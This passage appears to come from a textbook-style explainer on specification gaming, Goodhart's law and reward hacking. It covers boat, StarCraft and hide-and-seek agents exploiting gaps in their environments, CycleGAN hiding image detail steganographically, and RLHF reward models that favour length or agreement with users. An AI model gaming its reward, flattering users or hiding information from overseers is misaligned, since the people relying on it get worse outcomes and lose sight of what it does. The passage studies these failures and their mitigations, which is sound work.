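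TasteVal also gives a clear score after every attempt, drawn from the same kind of data as the final test. An agent can keep whatever raises the score without knowing why it works. An ACED agent never sees the true outcome, and in some worlds the reported outcome is misleading. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by withholding it in four problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

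Hidden confounders are a smaller danger in TasteVal's experiments than in ACED's records. TasteVal's coding agent changes the data or settings and retrains the network, so its results come from interventions. Random variation can still make those results misleading, but no unseen factor has determined which settings go with which networks. ACED's records do contain such factors, and an agent with 15 experiments can't test every control that looks promising.

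Prior knowledge probably matters a lot too. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about machine learning, and combining known techniques helps a lot in TasteVal. ACED's random causal roles make such knowledge unreliable. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds in which knowledge of the subject narrows the search without revealing the answer, which would help show how much of the gap prior knowledge explains.

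Even TasteVal leaves out part of what researchers do. *rTaste* (2026), a benchmark in which agents start from an existing paper and decide what to test, points out that TasteVal gives the agent its problem. Scientists usually know more about their subject than an ACED agent does, but they often have to choose their own question and measure of success, which TasteVal's main test supplies.

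## How search finds gaps in its constraints

An agent that learns from its own actions learns their effects in the program it runs in, which may differ from the program its designers think they wrote. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the block upside down, which raised that face and earned the reward without any stacking.

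### Intended and enforced constraints

Designers have a set of acceptable behaviours in mind, but the program allows a larger set because it excludes only what somebody wrote a rule against. In the Lego task, the designers wanted the arm to stack the blocks, but the program allowed anything the arm could do. A perfect search returns the allowed behaviour with the highest score, even if the designers would find it unacceptable. We call such a behaviour an exploit.

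Common sense and physical plausibility don't limit the search unless someone puts them into the program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a lens system designed by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies its best candidates. The system was twice as good as earlier designs and met every formal requirement, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness. Krakovna and colleagues point out that most unstated assumptions of this kind are details that never occurred to the designer, so rereading the specification is unlikely to reveal them.

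The gap can be in the score or in the environment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a follow-up to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, sort their cases this way but admit that the boundary is blurred. Both collections cover cases researchers found surprising enough to report, so they show how exploits arise but not how common they are.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose one candidate behaviour in 100,000 is a high-scoring exploit, and a program tries candidates at random. The chance that it finds at least one exploit in n tries is

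1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

| Tries | Chance of finding an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a gap in the constraints. A designer who checks a thousand candidates will probably see no exploits, but a search through a million will almost certainly find one. Even if the designer removes nine out of ten exploits, a search through a million candidates still has a 63% chance of finding one of the rest, and searching ten million brings the chance back to 99.995%.

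Learning changes these odds because it builds on partial success. Suppose the exploit takes five steps, with ten options at each step, so one sequence in 100,000 is right. Random search needs 100,000 tries on average. If each correct step raises the score a little, a learner can keep that step and look for the next one. It needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in total.

If the early steps earn no reward, however, a learner has nothing to build on and may settle for another behaviour that already earns some. This often puts the intended behaviour at a disadvantage. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulated world in which a robot can either cover dirt with a rug, which takes one action once it reaches the dirt, or pick the dirt up, carry it to a bin and drop it in. The reward comes from a simple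 sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt earns as much as picking it up, and delivering it to the bin earns nothing extra. Random exploration easily finds the rug but is unlikely to complete the delivery. Lehman and colleagues likewise note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than reaching the real goal.

### Flawed scores in a boat race and a battle

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent's score was on average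 20% higher than that of human players.

The problem came from both the score and the environment. If the targets had stayed down once hit, the agent would have had to follow the course to find more. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designers have to examine a reward together with the environment where an agent will collect it.

A similar loop appeared in battles between small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers rewarded their agents for damaging enemy units, measured as lost hit points or shield points, hoping this would guide them towards winning. But units of the Protoss faction have shields that recharge, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and then attack again. Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 100 shield points. Destroying it earns 200 points once, whereas repeatedly stripping its shields and letting them recharge earns 100 points per round,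 which adds up to more from the third round on.

There is a known way to prevent loops of this kind when the flaw is in an intermediate reward. The designer gives every situation a value φ and rewards only the change in value:

extra reward = φ(new situation) − φ(old situation)

The full version also discounts later rewards. If φ falls as the enemy's remaining points rise, damaging the enemy earns reward and its recharging loses the same amount, so a cycle of damage and recharging earns nothing. Osei uses rewards of this form because they provably leave the best policy unchanged. But they don't repair a flaw in the main reward, which in CoastRunners was the game's own score.

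### Environments that allow too much

In other StarCraft experiments, the researchers dropped the intermediate rewards. The agents' rewards rose because the agents learned to run out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units. Outside it, the computer player built into StarCraft took over and fought fairly well. The researchers had thought the agents were learning to fight. Changing how the agents were scored would not have helped, since the researchers did want the agents' side to win, so they changed the rules about what happened at the boundary.

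In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but were not rewarded for doing so.

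The seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, a move the researchers called box surfing. This was possible because an agent that grabs a box is attached to it, and an agent can push itself in any horizontal direction even when it is not touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab it, push itself forward and take the box along. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had not foreseen this. Each of these rules seems reasonable on its own, so a designer would have had to consider them together to notice the gap.

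Removing a rule can also reveal that it was enforcing more than people realised. In a standard task, a simulated humanoid learns to walk, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a certain height. This cutoff saves computing time and stops the thrashing after a fall from obscuring which earlier steps were good. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed it in a search for as many different gaits as possible, which they classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They had assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible, but the humanoid fell over immediately and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Only the cutoff had required it to stay upright. This is a mild case, because the researchers were looking for unusual gaits. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that solved a similar task by turning over and walking on its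 elbows.

### A photograph hidden in a map

Exploits can also arise without reinforcement learning. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of images, such as aerial photographs and maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Further networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which forces the generated maps to look like maps. The loss also includes

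‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which measures how much a photograph x or a map y changes when the networks translate it and then translate it back. The designers hoped that this would make F preserve the content of the photograph, for example by drawing a building wherever there was a roof.

A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the original could not be restored from a normal map. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu et al., 2017) found that the network hid the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern. In one example, the map showed plain grey where the photograph had a white roof with black dots, but the dots reappeared in the restored photograph.

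An image has plenty of room for such a pattern. Suppose a map has 256 × 256 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. The network can store one bit in each value by either raising it by one or leaving it alone. Nobody will see the difference, but the map can carry 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed version of a small photograph.

The designers had assumed that the map would carry its information visibly, but the loss did not require this. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a later attempt to close this gap. CycleGAN hides its information in the finest patterns of an image, so the researchers used a filter to remove these patterns from generated microscope images of cell nuclei. The filter also removes real details, such as small spots inside the nuclei, though the researchers considered these unnecessary for their task.

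### Winning inside a learned simulator

In these cases people had written the environment or the loss. If the environment is itself a trained network, the gap can be a wrong correlation that the network has learned. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller for a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs:

1. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions.
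2. They trained one network to compress each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a second network to predict the next compressed frame, and whether the player would die, from what had happened so far and the player's next action.
4. They trained a small controller entirely inside the second network's predictions.
5. They tested the controller in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Movement has no such effect in the real game. A lack of relevant training data is a more likely cause than a confounder, because the recorded actions were random. Random play contains few long, purposeful sequences of movements, so the network had little to base its predictions on when the controller produced them. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the failure to situations far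 from the training distribution. The controller was rewarded for reaching situations in which the simulator's errors favoured it, much as the attacker in the Go experiments sought out positions that KataGo had rarely encountered.

Raising a setting called temperature made the simulator's predictions more random, which partly solved the problem. The table shows how many time steps the player survived on average, out of a maximum of 2,100.

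| Temperature in training | Inside the simulator | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions, no training | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. The controller survived almost to the end without learning anything useful, and in the real game it did slightly worse than random actions. Raising the temperature makes the simulator more random, so tricks that depend on its exact behaviour become unreliable and dodging works better. If the temperature is too high, the simulated game becomes too hard to learn from. Choosing the temperature by scores inside the simulator would have selected the worst setting, and identifying the best one required testing in the real game.

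### What happens after a patch

The hide-and-seek experiment is an example of people or opponents closing one gap after another. In early versions the playing area had no boundary, and some hiders learned to pick up a wall or box and run away behind it forever, though Packt Hub reports that this was rare. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers put walls around the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The published version deducts ten points from agents that go too far outside.

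After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. After only ten million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But the seekers could still climb the locked ramps, and by 380 million games they had learned to bring a box to a ramp, climb onto the box and ride it.

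The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes too. This was a sound defence, but their reward kept falling, probably because one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box. Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the wall. If the researchers had added that wall, their first patch had made the later exploit possible.

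Lehman and colleagues describe a similar sequence in simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to jump. The researcher first scored the creatures by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which fell over head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored almost ten times better without jumping.

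Patching a gap works when the best behaviour search can still reach is one the designers wanted. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, found that they fell over to gain speed instead of walking. He gave each creature time to collapse before scoring began and fixed several errors in the simulated physics, and the creatures eventually evolved many realistic ways of moving.

It also helps to measure behaviour in the environment where it matters. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to respond to the test's fixed inputs by not copying themselves. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up copying, so many passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking how fast the organisms copied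 themselves in their normal environment, which left no separate test to exploit.

### What an explicit constraint achieves

Designers can penalise or forbid a particular behaviour instead of changing the score. In the cleaning world, which has four pieces of dirt, a robot trained only on the sensor's count covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then penalised covering dirt and still holding a piece when time ran out. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, although both robots ended with the same sensor reading.

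The second robot's training differed in more than the penalty. It also included 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of each batch of training examples, and it ran for 800 episodes instead of 500. Even so, the robot did not entirely stop exploiting the sensor. By Osei's own account, it was still holding a third piece of dirt at the end.

In this world, Osei proves an exact relationship:

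increase in the sensor's count = pieces delivered + penalised events

If a program allowed at most K penalised events, the number of deliveries would therefore be at least the sensor's increase minus K in every episode. Osei did not train a robot with such a hard limit, but the proof is sound because dirt that the robot deals with can end up only under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's grip. If the robot could also push dirt out of the sensor's view, the count would rise without a delivery or a penalty, and the guarantee would fail. A person can list every possibility in a five-by-five grid, but in larger worlds an explicit constraint rules out only the exploits somebody has thought of, and the search can still find others.

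Sometimes it is enough to remove a system's access to whatever it misuses. A controller from the AI company DeepMind learned to hold the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor steady with magnetic coils. It used some coils meant for a different purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists feared it would break. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma. This worked because the danger came from specific coils that the controller did not need.

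Forbidding an action doesn't always prevent its result. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push a box around clumsily. Instead, a search program found ways of hitting the box that forced the gripper open and left the box wedged inside. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time evolved programs could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever. These met the limit by using no processor time, but they didn't do the job.

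### What an exploit requires

An exploit requires feedback about how the implemented system responds and some way of repeating what scored well, but no understanding of what the designers wanted. People often call these behaviours cheating, which suggests that the system knew a rule and broke it, but the cases support this simpler explanation.

In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One network had evolved to start with a move extremely far away, and it won many games because its opponents expanded their internal representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network had no information about its opponents' memory, but the move led to wins, and evolution kept the networks that won.

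The CoastRunners agent's reward had no term for finishing the race either. The agent had correctly learned that circling the lagoon earns more points. Unlike an image classifier's shortcut, which stops working when conditions change, many exploits keep working as long as the program stays the same. The designers were wrong to assume that points and good racing would still go together once an agent started optimising the points.

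The absence of known exploits is therefore weak evidence that an environment has none. Baker and colleagues found that when they trained on too few examples at a time, the agents never learned to defend against ramps, so training that way would not have revealed box surfing. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. Earlier methods had mostly failed at this task, but a newer agent completed it in 40% of attempts. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, during which monsters change their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a weak algorithm may stay close to the intended behaviour only because it can't find the alternatives, so an accurate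 specification matters more as algorithms improve.

Knowing the designers' purpose would help only if it affected what the system did. A person paid by the point could fully understand boat racing and still circle the lagoon instead of finishing the race. Language-model agents that can describe their task in words have also exploited gaps in their constraints.

### Valued discoveries come from the same process

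In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a way of pressing on an opponent's stone from diagonally above, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and some spectators thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. David Silver, one of the program's developers, attributes such originality to stacking "micro discoveries" on top of each other millions of times. Search finds exploits in the same way, by building on partial successes.

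The convention about the third and fourth lines was an unstated constraint, like the assumption that a boat should follow the course. The developers welcomed AlphaGo's departure from it because they wanted AlphaGo to win under the rules of Go, and the program enforced those rules in full. A search restricted to behaviour people expect would not have produced move 37 or the upside-down Lego block. Krakovna and colleagues place both on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution.

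Sometimes the unstated assumption is wrong. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined simulated optical parts to produce entangled light particles, whose properties are linked in ways that classical physics cannot explain. He was sure that the parts he allowed could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, a measure of its complexity, but the program reported ten. The result was real, and it took him and his supervisor several days of discussion to work out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s. By contrast, when another search, for low-energy arrangements of carbon, put all the atoms at the same point in space, the cause was an error in the physicists' model.

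## Why a good measure fails once it is optimised

Designers usually choose a score (the proxy reward) because it correlates with the outcome they want (the true reward), as points seemed to correlate with good racing in CoastRunners. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers pick a score that tracks their goal within the ordinary range of behaviour they have in mind. The correlation comes from a time when nobody was optimising the score.

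An agent that optimises the score behaves differently from the people or programs whose behaviour produced the correlation. It intervenes on variables that drivers, doctors or writers used to set for their own reasons. The correlation can disappear if it depended on those reasons.

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that patterns seen in past data tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon [them] for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, adversarial and causal.

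### Errors, extremes and opponents

The regressional mechanism is the simplest. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best.

The damage depends on how large the errors can get. Suppose the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The score is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000 and 10 to 50 points too high for the other one. Across all candidates, the correlation between score and quality is 0.7. The table shows the average quality of the highest-scoring candidate.

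| Number of candidates | Quality of the highest scorer (points above average) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 |

A wider search helps at first, but with 10,000 candidates the winner's score almost always contains a large error. If the errors were normally distributed, quality would keep rising with the score, but more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

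In the extremal mechanism, the relationship between score and goal changes at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Readings from ordinary days are then a misleading guide to storm damage. The Doom controller that made fireballs vanish had the same problem, because it reached situations that its simulator had little data on.

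The adversarial mechanism involves somebody else with different aims. For example, British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

### Raising the score without affecting the goal

The causal mechanism requires neither extreme values nor an opponent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose longer answers are usually better because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Suppose that

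length = I + N₁
quality = I + N₂,

where I is how informative an answer is, N₁ and N₂ are independent noise, and all three have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For every extra unit of length, answers are half a unit better on average. A reader who picks out existing answers that are two units longer than average will get answers that are one unit better. But if a program pads its answers until they are two units longer, it carries out do(length = 2), and quality stays at its average of 0 because length does not appear in the equation for quality.

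Picking long answers works to some extent, but making answers longer does not, even though the data are the same in both cases. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise hold that selecting among existing cases can lead to regressional and extremal failures, but that causal failures require an intervention. Reinforcement learning starts out much like selection, since it makes high-scoring answers more likely. But each later round samples answers from a model that training has already changed, so the process can end with padded answers that no ordinary writer would have produced.

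An intervention can break the link between score and goal in three places:

- It can change the score directly, as when a teacher who wants pupils to learn simply raises their grades.
- It can change something that lies between the goal and the score. If the goal is to have no fire and the measure is a silent smoke alarm, a fan that blows the smoke away silences the alarm while the fire burns on.
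- It can change a common cause of both. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their marks in two tests may both improve, but one mark will then be a poorer guide to the other.

In the last case the pupils may well be better off, but more of the same training will help them less and less. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that a causal failure can happen without any misunderstanding. A planner who knows exactly how wind speed varies across a region may still get less power than expected, because a large number of windmills slows the wind.

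### When is it reward hacking?

A strict definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the total reward a policy earns on average. Switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never make things worse.

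In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe despite leaving out the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner.

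This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this policy earns 0.5 points and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns a full point but is worth only 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Considering only policies that are close to the best possible does not change the result.

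By this standard almost every proxy is hackable, so the definition does little to separate good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". It also counts harmless cases, such as a robot that earns a low proxy reward and a high true one by solving climate change instead of washing the dishes. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which optimisation led to reward hacking for five of nine flawed proxies.

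Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the agent with a base policy π₀, such as ordinary human driving or an existing controller. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when two conditions hold:

correlation between proxy and true reward under π₀ = r > 0
J_true(π) < J_true(π₀), where π is a policy optimised for the proxy.

Under this definition, a proxy is hacked when it correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour (the base policy), but optimising it leads to worse results than that behaviour. The first condition excludes proxies that never tracked the true reward, and the second sets a clear threshold. The drawback is that the verdict depends on the base policy. The boat circling the lagoon does worse than a driver who finishes the race, but no worse than one who never leaves the start. An agent that exploits its proxy but still does better than a poor base policy does not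 count as hacking.

### Average speed and cheap insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in several simulators. In one, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a highway. The agent controls a few of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short journeys, so the true reward falls as average commute time rises. The proxy is the average speed of all cars. When all the cars drive as people do, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes.

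The agent learned to stop a car permanently on the on-ramp, so the cars behind it couldn't merge and traffic on the highway kept moving fast. Suppose 40 cars on the highway and ten from the ramp would all drive at 18 metres per second after merging. If the ten cars stand still and the other 40 drive at 25, the average speed of all 50 cars rises to 20, even though the ten drivers never arrive.

In another simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises keeping the cost of insulin low. The proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, which imitates a standard insulin controller, probably because the controller gives more insulin when blood sugar is too high. Blood sugar would then be a confounder, since it affects both the cost of insulin and the patient's health. An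 agent that saves money by withholding insulin makes the patient ill.

A third simulator models a pandemic. The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of its decisions. The table shows the median true reward from five training runs for each case. Higher is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy optimised with the best penalty | True reward optimised |
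|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |

The penalty in the fourth column is a form of regularisation that reduces the agent's reward when it departs from the base policy. With this penalty, the same flawed proxies led to better results than the base policy in all three tasks. However, these are best-case results, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried many types and strengths of penalty and report the ones with the highest true reward, which designers normally cannot measure.

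### How far a correlation can be trusted

The penalty works because it keeps the agent in situations where the proxy is still informative. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent has changed the frequencies of situations and actions. It is the sum of (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency over all of them, so making a rare event common increases it a lot. If an event goes from happening 1% of the time to 11%, and everything else becomes proportionally rarer, the divergence is about 1. At 18% it is almost 3.

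Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

(1/0.8) · (1 − √(0.36 × 1)) = 0.5 standard deviations.

A divergence of 1 is the smallest with which a proxy gain of this size is possible, so this is the most the formula can guarantee here. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a tighter limit:

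true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

| Divergence | Guaranteed true gain (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Guaranteed true gain (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Under both formulas, the correlation guarantees an improvement in the true reward only up to a divergence of about 2.8. Beyond that point, the true reward may still have improved, but it may also have fallen. With a weaker correlation of 0.5, the first formula guarantees a gain of only 0.27 at a divergence of 1, and none beyond 1.33.

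Both formulas assume that the agent only does things the base policy sometimes does. If it does anything else, the old correlation contains no information about the result. Designers also have to estimate r without observing the true reward directly. In some environments, no policy is guaranteed to produce a gain, even though some policy would improve both rewards.

#### What the penalty should measure

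Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in the probability of each action, but this failed in the insulin task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy by this measure, even though the small differences add up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. The best penalty of this kind gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy. Penalising changes in how often each situation and action occurs gave a better reward, −47.6 thousand.

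The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt. They can differ when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it encounters later.

The form of the penalty also matters. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes about 7 to the KL penalty, but about 1,000 to a chi-squared penalty. A high enough proxy reward can therefore outweigh the KL penalty even for very strange answers.

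### What staying close costs

A penalty for unusual behaviour also discourages good behaviour that happens to be unusual. A penalty for departing from human play would have counted heavily against AlphaGo's move 37. The resulting loss in performance can be large. In the pandemic task, training on the true reward improved the result from −12.26 to −2.65, while the best penalised policy reached only −10.24, which is about a fifth of the possible improvement. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the best penalty achieved around 85% of the possible improvement.

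The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. In the traffic task, one version of the chi-squared penalty left the true reward at −54.35 thousand when its coefficient was 0.00001. At four times that strength, the true reward was −1.15 thousand, the best result of all. At 20 times, it was −1.85 thousand, closer to the base policy's −2.28 thousand. A designer who set the penalty slightly too low would have ended up with blocked on-ramps, and could not have seen the problem from the proxy, because average speed was high.

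### Reward models that learn from human ratings

No formula measures whether a chatbot's answer is good, so developers often train a reward model to predict it. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network learns to give the better one a higher score. The usual formula turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

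Further training then makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Such a reward model is a correlated proxy almost by construction. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its average squared error is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8. But this bound applies to answers like those used to measure the error, and the language model's answers become less like them as the model changes.

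The reward model can learn to reward anything that correlated with good ratings, such as length or agreement with the user. If users are usually right, answers that agree with them are usually correct, so the reward model may learn to score agreement itself. A language model optimised for that score will also agree with users who are wrong. The problem is worse if raters like agreement for its own sake, because the ratings are then a flawed proxy, and predicting them perfectly would not help.

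Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model of 70 million. They used a larger reward model, with eight billion parameters, as a substitute for the true reward. When they optimised the language model for the small reward model's score without a penalty, the score from the larger one fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best KL penalty it rose to 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94.

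Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, also compared the optimised answers with the original ones. With the chi-squared penalty, the optimised answers won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five training runs. With the KL penalty, they won about as often in most runs but only 12% of the time in the worst one. The improvements are small, so the chi-squared penalty helped here mainly by preventing an occasional severe failure. The larger reward model was also an imperfect standard, since it too could be hacked with enough optimisation. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the figures cannot be used to estimate how often deployed chatbots exploit their rewards.

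Combining several reward models is another common defence. In a similar experiment by Liu and colleagues, it raised the larger model's score only from 15.97 to 16.12. If the reward models learned from the same ratings, they probably picked up the same correlates, which would help explain the small gain.

The causal diagram suggests a more direct correction, which is to intervene on length. Developers can lengthen an answer without adding information, then ask people which version they prefer. Adding such pairs to the training data separates length from informativeness, much as altered pictures separated a smile from a watermark. The same approach could work for agreement, using pairs of prompts in which the user states opposite opinions on the same question. In both cases, someone must first suspect that length or agreement is a problem.

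### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

If nobody can list the proxy's flaws, designers can try to protect against all of them at once. Liu and colleagues assume only that the true reward has a certain correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. Many different rewards satisfy this condition. Their method trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

maximise over policies: the minimum, over all rewards with correlation r, of J(policy, reward)

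The inner minimum has an exact solution, the right-hand side of the formula for the guaranteed gain. The agent can therefore optimise that expression directly, without searching through possible rewards.

Liu and colleagues compared this with Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty. The table gives the true reward, then the worst-case reward. Worst-case figures are in standard deviations relative to the base policy, so zero means no change. The traffic figures are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

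| Task | True reward: base policy / chi-squared penalty / worst-case training | Worst case: chi-squared penalty / worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 / −666 / −750 | −19,600 / −268 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 / −49.7 / −48.2 | −27.5 / −1.7 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 / −12.84 / −11.01 | −5,310,000 / −63 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 / 16.51 / 16.32 | −1.84 / −0.10 |

Worst-case training made the worst case much less severe in every task, though it reduced the true reward somewhat in the traffic and chatbot tasks. Some worst-case values are enormously negative because a correlation under the base policy barely restricts the reward in situations that policy rarely reaches, so the worst possible reward there can be terrible. All four worst cases remain below zero even after worst-case training, so the method reduces the severity of harm but does not rule it out.

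Knowing more about the true reward helps. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. Under that assumption, the worst case was better than the base policy in both tasks they tested, by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. But the proxies were flawed because they left out features such as commute time or political cost. When the researchers allowed the true reward to include a missing feature of this kind, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so improvement over the base policy was no longer guaranteed.

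The method also needs a value for r, which nobody knows in practice. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. In the traffic task, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and only 0.3 and 0.4 led to a higher true reward than the base policy. With the others, the agent did worse than ordinary driving, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

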